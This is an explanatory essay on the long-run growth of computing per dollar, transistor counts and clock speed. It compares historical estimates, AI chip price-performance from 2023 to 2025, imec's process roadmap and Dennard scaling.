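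Nordhaus's table does not fit the continuous acceleration that Kurzweil described in 2001, because its doubling times lengthen for forty years, fall abruptly and then lengthen slightly. Moravec's figures accelerate more smoothly. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998), a chart of 150 machines, shows computing per dollar rising a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, and faster still after that. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) gives doubling times of two years up to 1980, 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. From 1940 to 1995, these add up to about 32 doublings, about the same total as Nordhaus's, although the two men disagree about how the pace changed over that period.

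Moravec and Nordhaus differ most over the years before the Second World War. Moravec found a thousandfold gain in forty years, or about ten doublings, whereas Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain in capability and almost no improvement in cost. Labour probably explains part of the difference. Moravec's chart shows how much speed $1,000 of machine provides, but Nordhaus also counted the cost of labour. An adding machine still needed a clerk, so a cheaper machine made little difference to the total cost while the clerk's wage stayed the same.

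Nagy and colleagues tested the shape of the trend more formally. They fitted each of their six series to a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case:

log y(t) = (1/λ) log(1 + λ(α + βt))

Here y is performance at time t, and α and β set the level and pace. When λ approaches zero the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. Otherwise, the doubling time changes along a straight line:

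T(t) = (ln 2 / β) × (1 + λ(α + βt))

The slope of that line is λ ln 2. If λ were −0.1, for example, the doubling time would shrink by about 25 days each year until it reached zero. λ was negative for all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected constant doubling times.

Nagy and colleagues then compared the power function with Kurzweil's double exponential and with two exponentials joined at a break, as in Nordhaus's account. They scored each curve on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-piece curve scored better than the power function in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse in four. All the differences were too small to settle which curve was best. Nagy and colleagues were reluctant to treat the breaks as technological revolutions, and pointed out that a model that allows one break gives no reason to rule out another.

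The test used data from a compilation published in 2006. It shows that growth had accelerated over the preceding century or so, but it doesn't cover the slower growth that AI Impacts later found in the 2010s.

### What the price of a computer includes

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi challenged the claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months. He relied on quality-adjusted price indexes, which economists use to separate a change in price from a change in the product. If a computer with a 100 MHz processor costs $500 more than an otherwise similar 60 MHz one, the difference indicates what buyers will pay for the extra speed. Economists can estimate such values for many features and then calculate how much the price of a fixed set of features has fallen.

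Tuomi found much lower rates than Kurzweil did. In the studies he collected, quality-adjusted mainframe prices fell by 21 percent a year in the early 1960s and by 22 percent a year from 1951 to 1984. Personal computer prices fell by 28 to 30 percent a year in the 1980s. He concluded that declines of 20 to 30 percent a year were typical, and that prices halved every 32 to 45 months.

He seems to have converted these price declines as if they were growth rates. A price that falls by 20 percent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30 percent halves in 23. Even with this correction, what a dollar buys would double only 16 to 26 times in fifty years.

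Kurzweil's chart showed calculations per second for a fixed sum, while a quality-adjusted price index measures what buyers pay for a whole computer. Buyers may be willing to pay much less than twice as much for a computer that is twice as fast, so the two measurements can differ and both be correct.

Nordhaus compared US official price indexes for computers, which fell by roughly 20 percent a year between 1969 and 2004, with his own price of computing power, which fell by 51 percent a year over nearly the same period. Over 35 years, computing per dollar would double 10 times at the first rate and 26 times at the second. One reason he gives for the difference is that a computer contains much besides its processor. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 chip cost $218 and the Dell computer around it $809, and the price of drives, ports and assembly had fallen more slowly than the price of calculation.

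This explains only a small part of the gap. If calculation had shrunk from the whole value of a computer to a quarter of it, as Nordhaus supposes in an example, removing the other parts would add two doublings. The rest must come mainly from how the indexes treat performance. Nordhaus observes that the official indexes used features such as clock speed and memory size in place of a direct measure of performance.

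Tuomi's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that computing power depends on the task, so no general data could show that it grew exponentially. Nordhaus's comparison of benchmarks suggests that this makes any exact count uncertain by one or two doublings per decade, which is far too little to cancel out the growth.

### Conflicting estimates from 2000 to 2017

After 2000, the measured growth rate began to depend more on the choice of hardware and benchmark. In the series by Muehlhauser and Rieber, instructions per second per dollar grew by 77 percent a year between 2000 and 2014, as fast as in the last decade of Nordhaus's data. A list on Wikipedia implied even faster growth in floating-point operations per dollar from 1997 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* examined a later version of the list, which implied a tenfold gain about every five years.

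AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that the price of computing on the cheapest hardware for 32-bit arithmetic fell more slowly between 2011 and 2017 than before. At that rate, a tenfold gain in computing per dollar would take 10 to 16 years, up from four. A follow-up, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), found that the same gain would take 17 years for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for computer graphics that are useful for AI because they perform many simple calculations at once.

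| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia list, 2015 version | 1997–2015 | 0.9 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 2000–2014 | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts, cheapest 32-bit hardware | 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 years |
| AI Impacts, GPUs, 32-bit | about 2007–2020 | 5.1 years |

The evidence for the fast estimates is weaker. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying to confirm the Wikipedia list's price for 2015 but could not, and the lowest price they found elsewhere was more than ten times higher. The Muehlhauser and Rieber series appears to include only ordinary processors and to decline sharply in its last few years. The slower estimates also have a weakness, since they use theoretical peak speeds and a number format that chip designers were beginning to neglect.

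*Trends in GPU price performance*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an intermediate estimate. In a sample of 470 GPUs, floating-point operations per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. For the GPUs that AI researchers used, they doubled every 2.1 years, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.1 years.

The essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023 and argues that growth has continued with essentially no slowdown. The chart and the GPU estimates can both be accurate because they track different machines. The chart follows the best computer available, so it jumps whenever a better kind of chip comes on the market, while the GPU estimates measure only how much GPUs improve.

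### Shorter numbers and specialised circuits

AI programs tolerate imprecise arithmetic better than most scientific programs do, so designers can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. Operations on shorter numbers need fewer transistors and less data, so each halving of the number of bits lets a chip of the same size perform roughly twice as many operations per second. Going from 32 bits to 4 therefore gives about three doublings.

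Designers have also added circuits for the operations that neural networks repeat most often. A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. A tensor core does many of these at once on a small block of numbers. This saves much of the time and power needed to fetch instructions and move data for each operation separately.

In the follow-up by AI Impacts, GPU prices per operation fell at rates that would produce a tenfold gain in performance per dollar in 17 years for 32-bit numbers, 10 years for 16-bit numbers and 5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds. Those rates equal 2.0, 3.3 and 6.6 doublings per decade, so more than two-thirds of the fastest rate depends on shorter numbers and special circuits. However, the comparison exaggerates their lasting contribution, because a new circuit produces a single jump, and fitting a growth rate around that jump makes it look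 like a steady trend.

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, separates the effects more cleanly by tracking speed per AI chip at a fixed 16-bit format, which grew 36 percent a year. Speed in 32-bit arithmetic grew at a similar rate. Optimised number formats and tensor cores added further gains. Rahman measured speed, not price, so the figures do not translate directly into price-performance.

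Both sources of improvement have limits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. After 4 bits there are at most two halvings left, and they are useful only if a model still works with such coarse numbers. The gain from special circuits is limited by the share of a chip's effort that goes into overhead. If that share is h, removing all of it multiplies performance by

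1 / (1 − h)

If 90 percent of the effort were overhead, removing all of it would improve price-performance by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, but only once. After that, price-performance can improve only through better transistors, cheaper production, better use of memory or lower profit margins.

### AI chips from 2023 to 2025

The most recent series covers the AI chips that companies bought. Epoch AI combined quarterly sales and prices for 24 chips and divided their total performance by the money spent on them, in constant dollars, so each chip counts in proportion to its share of spending. Performance is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore doesn't change a chip's score.

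Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower rate of about 40 percent a year. The average dollar bought 560 billion bit-operations per second in the first quarter and 1.4 trillion in the last, which is 1.3 doublings in two and three-quarter years.

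Growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, because most spending went to one generation of Nvidia chips whose price fell slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The estimate of 1.7 years therefore depends largely on a single change of generation, and a slightly earlier or later period would give a noticeably different result.

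Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. It therefore provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar. That is 5.2 doublings over this longer period of roughly nine years, again one every 1.7 years.

The price of a chip also depends on the seller's profit. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a difference of 1.3 doublings. But Epoch AI valued Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's high margin. An outside buyer would probably have paid more for the Google chip, which might have removed much of its advantage.

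Nvidia's H20 was at the other extreme, with a third of the H100's performance per dollar. In the third quarter of 2025, the best and worst chips in the data differed by a factor of 18, or 4.2 doublings. At the average rate of growth, an improvement that large would take seven years.

Changes in profit margins can also affect the trend. If competition forced Nvidia to halve its prices, price-performance would double without any improvement in the chips, and a shortage could have the opposite effect. Memory prices have behaved this way before. In figures Tuomi cites, the price index for memory chips fell about 41 percent a year in the late 1970s but only 19 percent a year between 1986 and 1996, with large swings from year to year. Epoch AI's prices cover the chip or module, not the complete server, and its performance figures are theoretical peaks. Insufficient memory or slow connections between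 chips can leave much of that performance unused.

### A rough total to 2026

Nordhaus and Kurzweil count almost the same number of doublings up to 2005. Nordhaus's rates give 40.5 doublings from 1945 to 2005. Kurzweil's 2024 book gives 54 from 1939 to 2023, of which 13.5 came after 2005, leaving 40.5 from 1939 to 2005. The different starting dates should matter little, since Nordhaus found that the cost of computing barely improved just before 1945.

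The estimate is less certain after 2005. One way to extend Nordhaus's series is to use the growth rate for GPUs from 2006 to 2016, and Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 with the GB300 after that. The slowest GPU rate adds 2.0 doublings by 2016, and the 2.5-year doubling time adds 4.1. Adding the 5.2 doublings from 2016 to 2025 brings the total to between 49 and 51. This is probably too low, because it leaves out any gain from switching from ordinary processors to GPUs.

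Kurzweil's series includes such switches. Adding his 13.5 doublings to Nordhaus's count for 2005 gives 54 doublings by 2023, and three more years at Epoch AI's rate bring the total to 56. That total is probably too high, because it also includes gains from using fewer bits per number.

The number of operations a dollar buys depends on the length of the numbers being processed. According to Epoch AI's data, the average dollar at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, equivalent to 350 billion operations on 4-bit numbers but at most 44 billion on 32-bit numbers. Kurzweil's figure of half a trillion calculations per dollar for a recent Nvidia chip is therefore plausible only for very short numbers. Between his starting value for 1939 and Epoch AI's average, computing per dollar doubled 55 times if measured with 4-bit numbers and at most 52 times with 32-bit numbers.

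A reasonable estimate is that computing per dollar doubled about 52 times between 1945 and 2026, with a range from 49 to 56. The final year is extrapolated because Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, when its later sales estimates were still incomplete. The extrapolation has little effect on the total, since a full year at the recent rate adds only 0.6 of a doubling, while estimates for 2005 to 2016 differ by several doublings.

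## Transistors per chip since 1959

Part of the rise in computing per dollar came from fitting more transistors on each chip. The most complex chips held one transistor in 1959 and hold hundreds of billions in 2026, which is about 38 doublings. Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, first described this growth as a matter of manufacturing cost.

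### The cheapest number of components

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. On a simple chip, the silicon and the package cost nearly the same however many components there are, so doubling the number almost halves the cost per component. But each added component can have a fault, and one fault can ruin the chip. The yield, or share of chips that work, therefore falls as components are added, and the cost of the faulty chips adds to the cost of each working one.

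Moore gave no formula, but a simple model reproduces his argument. Suppose that a chip costs C to make and package, each component takes up an area a, and defects fall at random with density D. A chip with n components then has no defect with probability e^(−Dan), and the cost per working component is

c(n) = C × e^(Dan) / n

The cost per component is lowest when a chip has n = 1/(Da) components, where D is the density of defects and a is the area of each component. Halving either D or a doubles this number and halves the lowest cost per component.

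In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, so such a chip would have 20 times as many components and cost twice as much. He forecast 65,000 for 1975, assuming the number would keep doubling every year.

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through just five data points from 1959 to 1964. The first represented a single transistor, so his forecast of 65,000 components by 1975, almost exactly 2^16, implied one doubling for each year after 1959. He forecast ten more doublings from a record of fewer than six.

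Moore did check that such a chip was physically possible. Existing methods could place 500 components along an inch, or 250,000 on a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He did not expect heat to be a problem, because a flat chip has a surface for cooling close to every component, and smaller circuits can run faster at the same power per unit of area. He also saw no fundamental obstacle to perfect yields, which manufacturers could raise through engineering as far as was profitable.

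### The slower rate announced in 1975

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth since 1959 into three parts. He measured the first two and attributed the rest to what he called device and circuit cleverness.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverness | about 100 | 6.6 |
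| All three | about 65,000 | 16 |

The gains from cleverness came mostly from wasting less space. On early chips, wiring and the gaps that isolated components took up much of the surface. The chip that Moore plotted for 1975 was a 16,384-bit memory that passed packets of charge between neighbouring electrodes and needed no contacts inside the array. It had hardly any empty space left, so Moore estimated that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, or two doublings.

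Moore saw no reason for the other two sources to slow down. At their past rates they would produce 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years, which is close to the two-year doubling time he expected by the end of the 1970s. Brynjolfsson and McAfee used a doubling time of 18 months for their chessboard date, which matches neither of Moore's figures.

### From one transistor to 336 billion

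Moore's line gives 4,096 components for 1971, while Intel's 4004, the first single-chip processor, had 2,300 transistors. The line is higher because Moore plotted the most complex chips of any kind, and memory chips had more components than processors. The latest chip in the series is Rubin, an AI processor that Nvidia presented in January 2026 and says has 336 billion transistors.

The number of transistors per chip doubled 38.3 times between 1959, when it was one, and Rubin, an average of once every 21 months. From the 4004 to Rubin, it doubled 27.1 times, or once every two years. The average since 1959 is faster because the number doubled almost yearly in the 1960s.

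Designers can add transistors by packing them more densely, using a larger piece of silicon (a die) or putting several dies in one package. The 4004 measured 12 square millimetres and the Pentium 4 of 2000 measured 217. Rubin has two large dies, and the next table assumes that each fills the 858 square millimetres that a standard machine can print at once. If the dies were 10 percent smaller, the split between density and die size would shift by only 0.15 doublings.

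| Period | Doublings of transistors | From density | From a larger die | From a second die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–2000, 4004 to Pentium 4 | 14.2 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 2000–2026, Pentium 4 to Rubin | 13.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1971–2026 | 27.1 | 20.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 |

Density therefore rose about a millionfold in 55 years, doubling every 2.75 years, more slowly than the number of transistors per chip. The implied density for Rubin, about 200 million transistors per square millimetre, is plausible for 2026. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) gives 238 million for Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip that achieves this density partly by stacking logic circuits.

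The second row of the table overstates recent progress, because AI processors repeat a few simple circuits many times and so fit transistors more tightly than a Pentium 4 does. A fairer comparison is Nvidia's V100 of 2017, which had 21.1 billion transistors on one die of 815 square millimetres. Rubin, nine years later, is four doublings ahead. One of those comes from adding a second die, so density has doubled about three times, or once every three years.

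Adding dies raises the count without any progress in manufacturing. Cerebras sells a processor that covers most of a wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers normally cut many chips. It has 4 trillion transistors, 3.6 doublings more than Rubin, but each transistor takes up more space than Rubin's.

### How shrinking works and what resists it

A chip factory prints its patterns with light. A machine projects the image of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and chemical steps then turn the image into structures in the material below. If every length shrinks by 30 percent, each transistor needs 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its former area, and the density doubles. The narrowest line that a machine can print is

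width = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in the best case.

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), from the chip-industry newsletter Always Be Curious, gives a resolution of 13 nm for current machines, which have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.33, and 8 nm for their successors, which have an NA of 0.55. That step could make patterns 1.4 doublings denser. A further step to 0.75, so far only planned, would add 0.9 doublings. The 0.55 optics also shrink the mask's image twice as much in one direction, which halves the area the machine can print at once. Designers who want the largest dies will have to join two exposures or use more, smaller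 dies.

Leakage is harder to overcome than the difficulty of printing small transistors. A transistor's current runs through a channel from the source to the drain, and a third terminal, the gate, controls it. In a very short channel, the source and drain weaken the gate's control, and current leaks through even when the transistor is off. Manufacturers have therefore given the gate more contact with the channel. The gate first lay only on top of the channel, then covered three sides of a channel shaped like an upright fin (the FinFET), and in the newest chips surrounds a channel made of stacked thin horizontal sheets (the nanosheet transistor).

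A shorter channel also has to be thinner. *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*, from imec, a Belgian research centre that develops chip processes with most large manufacturers, explains that charge moves much less easily in silicon channels less than 10 nm thick. As a result, less current flows when the transistor is on.

The wires that connect transistors present a similar problem. Thin copper wires have a high resistance, partly because copper needs a lining to keep it from spreading into the surrounding material, and the lining takes up a larger share of a narrower wire. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034* reports that imec wants to switch to ruthenium around 2031 and space wires 12 to 16 nm apart, centre to centre, by 2037. An earlier imec roadmap, described in eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling*, had the spacing reach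 that range in 2030 and stay there. Manufacturers are also moving the power lines to the back of the wafer. Today power comes from the front and may have to pass through 15 or more layers of wiring, and the power lines take up space that signal wires could use.

Memory cells have nearly stopped shrinking. The type built into processors stores each bit in six transistors, and TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer, gave the same cell area of 0.021 square micrometres for its 5 nm process and for N3E, the main version of its 3 nm process. If memory takes up a share m of a chip and only the logic becomes denser, by a factor s, the whole chip becomes denser by

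1 / (m + (1 − m) / s)

When memory takes up half of a chip's area, doubling the density of the logic alone raises the chip's overall density by only a third, or 0.4 doublings. One remedy is to move memory to the silicon base that joins the dies in a package. According to Always Be Curious, imec plans to raise the memory density in that base from 40 to 300 megabits per square millimetre over 15 years, which is 2.9 doublings.

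### What a node name measures

Chip manufacturers call each generation of their process a node and name it after a length. The newest in mass production is N2, for 2 nm, and the next are named in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), such as A14 for 1.4 nm. Nothing on an N2 chip measures 2 nm. According to imec, neighbouring gates are 48 nm apart from centre to centre (the gate pitch), and neighbouring wires are 22 nm apart.

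The names do not even rank the processes reliably. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives a gate pitch of 50 nm for Intel's 18A, nominally a 1.8 nm process, and 45 nm for TSMC's older N3. A single real dimension does not rank them reliably either. The Czech portal Centrum.cz's *CEO Intelu* reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC places wires closer together in its N+3 process than Intel does in 18A (32.5 nm compared with 36 nm). Yet N+3 has only 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly fewer than the older Intel 4 process.

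A better measure is the area of a standard cell, the ready-made block that designers use to build logic. Its height is fixed for each node and its width is a multiple of the gate pitch, so height times gate pitch gives a unit of area that engineers can compare between nodes.

### imec's roadmap from N2 to A3

Tom's Hardware lists both dimensions for the nodes on imec's 2026 roadmap. The last two columns of the table follow from them.

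| Node | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Unit area | Doublings since N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² | 0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² | 0.3 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² | 0.6 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² | 0.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² | 1.2 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² | 1.7 |

Logic density would double 1.7 times in twelve years, or about once every seven years. If process node names were real lengths, going from 2 nm to 0.3 nm would double density 5.5 times.

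The gate pitch contributes little to the gain and stays at 42 nm from A10 through A5. It must fit the gate, insulation on both sides and a metal contact, and making any of these much narrower would increase leakage or resistance. Most of the gain comes from reducing the cell height, which is the number of wiring tracks that cross a cell times the distance between wires, or 6 × 22 = 132 nm at N2. By A3 the number of tracks falls from six to three, which doubles density. Closer wires add about 0.4 of a doubling and closer gates 0.3. Removing tracks is an example of what Moore in 1975 called cleverness, the source of gains that he thought was running out. Removing more tracks can hardly provide another doubling after A3, because a cell needs tracks for its inputs and output.

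Chips need two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which normally lie side by side with a gap between them. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which stacks one type on the other so the gap no longer adds to the cell's height. imec expects nanosheet transistors to last until the A10 node. It names CFETs as one option from A7 and as the way to reach at least A3.

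Mujtaba reports that this change gives 1.6 to 1.8 times the density of nanosheets, whereas the cell dimensions give only 1.2 times for the step from A10 to A7. Some cells may also become narrower, which the unit area does not capture. Using Mujtaba's range would add about half a doubling to the total for A3.

Denser logic is not necessarily faster. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations of a small test circuit in which the A7 version needed changes to the gate just to match the speed of N2. A5 and A3 each needed further changes to keep that speed. According to the same article, manufacturers are reluctant to adopt a new type of transistor because it requires large investments in tools, and they want one that will serve for several nodes.

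### Conflicting dates for A3 and A2

Reports on imec's plans put the A3 node in 2035, 2038 or 2040 and the A2 node anywhere from 2036 to 2043. Much of the disagreement arises because the reports use roadmaps from different years. In February 2023, imec expected A2 by 2036, with a new node every two to two and a half years. Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva* mentions a later slide with A3 in 2035. In May 2026, imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, presented a roadmap with A3 in 2038 and A2 around 2041.

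Mujtaba describes a second roadmap that puts A7 in 2034, A3 in 2040 and A2 in 2043. Both roadmaps have A14 in 2028 and the same order of nodes, but the first leaves about two and a half years between nodes and the second leaves three. Mujtaba adds that the years mark the end of development, not the start of production. That cannot explain why the second roadmap's dates are later, since it would make them earlier. A fair reading of imec's current position is 2038 to 2040 for A3 and 2041 to 2043 for A2, with production possibly later. If the 1.7 doublings took 14 years instead of 12, each would take just over eight years.

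In November 2026 Vandenameele said that CFETs would become commercial only with A5, in 2036. This changed the plan for A7, which would still use nanosheets, an option that imec had left open in September. The May roadmap had already scheduled A5 for 2035–2036, although 凤凰网 calls the 2036 date a three-year delay.

The dates have a record of slipping. In early 2023 A2 was 13 years away, and in May 2026 it was 15 years away.

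Prototypes are still far from a product. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) mentions a TSMC CFET test circuit with about 1,000 transistors. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) announces that Samsung has built stacked transistors at the 42 nm gate pitch that imec wants for A7. In imec's latest experiments, 85 percent of the lower transistors worked, up from 45 percent. A Rubin die has roughly 168 billion transistors, so even a failure rate of one in a billion would leave about 168 faulty ones.

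For A2, imec wants to replace the silicon channel with a two-dimensional material, a crystal whose single layers are about 0.7 nm thick and still conduct well. James (2026) reports in *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* that imec, TSMC and the machine maker ASML have made such transistors on a full-sized wafer at a pitch of 50 nm, and that 94 percent of them worked. Several problems remain. The n-type and p-type transistors work best with different materials, good layers normally grow at around 1,000 °C, and the usual method of adding impurities to improve conduction damages a sheet only a few atoms thick.

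### Factories, transistors and researchers

In 2024, TSMC put the cost of three planned factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. Even as factories become more expensive, the cost per transistor can keep falling, but only if the number of transistors per square millimetre rises faster than the price of finished silicon. If a square millimetre costs 50 percent more but holds twice as many transistors, each transistor costs 25 percent less.

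The cost per transistor may already have stopped falling. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated in 2020 that a TSMC wafer cost about $9,300 at the 7 nm node and $17,000 at 5 nm, or 1.8 times as much. TSMC claimed that logic density had also risen by a factor of 1.8, so a logic transistor cost as much as before. Memory cells had shrunk less, so a transistor in memory had become more expensive. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a new process is most expensive in its first years. Milind Shah of Google argued in 2023 that the cost per transistor had not fallen since the 28 nm node of about 2012, but Intel maintained for years after 2012 that its own cost was still falling. Manufacturers keep their costs secret, so outsiders cannot settle the question, but a return to the steep declines of earlier decades seems unlikely.

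Research has become more expensive too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated how much research it took to keep transistor counts doubling every two years. They added up the research spending of semiconductor companies and their suppliers and divided it by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at about the same rate. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

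Steady growth in the chip industry has required exponentially growing research effort, which counts against Kurzweil's assumption that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. Some of the spending went toward goals other than raising transistor counts, such as reducing power use, so the factor of 18 is probably somewhat too high. Even if it is three times too high, research effort still rose sixfold.

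### Whether Moore's law is dead

People who disagree about whether Moore's law still holds are often measuring different things. Samavedam's imec slides, *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, show transistor counts close to Moore's line from 1970 to 2020, and the figures for Rubin extend the trend to 2026. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until* calls the law alive because imec has planned further nodes to 2039. That plan is weak evidence because it doesn't show how much each node would improve density.

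Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead in 2022 because wafers had become much more expensive, so buyers could no longer expect twice the performance at the same price. His claim is about cost, and it fits most of the evidence on cost per transistor. Nvidia also has an interest in the claim, since it helps justify higher prices.

Semiconductor Digest's *…twice the number of components won't appear on the next IC chip* uses Moore's measure from 1965 and 1975, which counted the components on a single chip, not those in a package. By that measure, a second die in the package does not add to the count, and growth has slowed.

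| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package, 4004 to Rubin | 1971–2026 | 2.0 years |
| Transistors per package, V100 to Rubin | 2017–2026 | 2.3 years |
| Transistors per die, V100 to Rubin | 2017–2026 | 3.0 years |
| Logic density, imec's roadmap | 2026–2038 | 7 years |

Moore originally asked how many components make the cheapest chip, and the answer also points to a slowdown. Many companies now split a large processor into several smaller dies because that costs less than making one big one. Moore allowed for this in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems from separately packaged parts.

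Predictions of the law's end have a poor record too. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported an industry forecast that further shrinking would be uneconomical by 2021 and that stacking would replace it. Five years after that date, manufacturers are still placing gates and wires closer together, and none sells CFETs, a type of stacked transistor. imec's *Is Moore’s law dead?* says the traditional version of the law may be slowing but new methods could keep computing power growing.

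If the number of transistors per package keeps doubling every two years until 2038, it will double six more times. On imec's roadmap, denser logic would supply 1.7 of those doublings. The other 4.3 would require about 20 times as much silicon in each package, laid side by side or stacked in layers, which would add to the cost.

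## Clock speed and single-processor performance since 1971

The number of transistors per chip is still rising, but clock speed has barely changed since 2004. Intel's 4004 ran at up to 740 kHz (740,000 ticks a second) in 1971, and the company's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz (3.8 billion) at the end of 2004. Clock speed therefore doubled 12.3 times in 33 years, or once every 2.7 years.

Clock speed has risen by only 0.6 of a doubling in the 22 years since then. Tom's Hardware's *Intel leaker claims Nova Lake desktop chips have 5.1 GHz clock limit* gives a peak of 5.7 GHz for the flagship desktop processors of both Intel and its rival AMD. A special edition that Intel sold in 2024 reached 6.2 GHz, 0.7 of a doubling above the Pentium 4. Chips reach these speeds only in short bursts and when well cooled. TweakTown's *Intel Core Ultra 7 270K Plus CPU Review* (2026) lists the base clock of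 the 5.7 GHz Intel chip as 3.7 GHz, slightly below the Pentium 4's speed.

The next generation of desktop chips is unlikely to reach 7.6 GHz, the clock speed required for a full doubling since 2004. Leaked specifications in Cnews.cz's *Kompletní specifikace nové generace procesorů Intel unikly* put Intel's coming chips at no more than 5.5 GHz, although TSMC makes them with its 2 nm process. Hardwareluxx's *AMD Zen 6* repeats a rumour that AMD's chips will exceed 6 GHz, which AMD has not confirmed.

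### Dennard scaling

Clock speed rose for so long because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in 1974. Suppose that every length in a transistor, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, shrinks by a factor k, and that the voltage falls by the same factor. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, and the other quantities follow in a few steps:

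- The gate's capacitance C, the charge it stores per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k.
- The current I is proportional to the channel's width divided by its length, which does not change, times the square of the voltage, divided by the insulator's thickness. It therefore changes by k/k², which means that it also falls by k.
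- The delay, the time needed to charge the next gate, is CV/I. It changes by (1/k × 1/k) / (1/k), so it falls by k, and the clock can run k times as fast.
- The power per transistor is proportional to CV²f, where f is the clock speed. It changes by 1/k × 1/k² × k, so it falls by k².
- Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the chip. The power per unit of area does not change.

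With k = 1.4, one generation of shrinking gave designers twice as many transistors and a clock 40 percent faster, with no more heat per square millimetre.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, transistor counts could not have kept rising for decades, because the heat would have melted the chips. This is true only if clock speeds also rise. Transistor counts have kept doubling since Dennard scaling ended because designers stopped raising clock speeds.

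Clock speed rose partly because transistors got faster and partly because designers fit less work into each clock tick. A tick must last long enough for a signal to pass through a chain of logic gates, and designers shortened the chain by splitting each instruction into more, smaller steps. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, a presentation of the semiconductor industry's joint roadmap, attributes half of each doubling in clock speed to faster transistors and half to shorter chains. The shortening was nearly over by then. Kahng put the practical minimum at 14 to 16 gate delays per tick, because when steps are very short, too much of each tick goes to passing results on.

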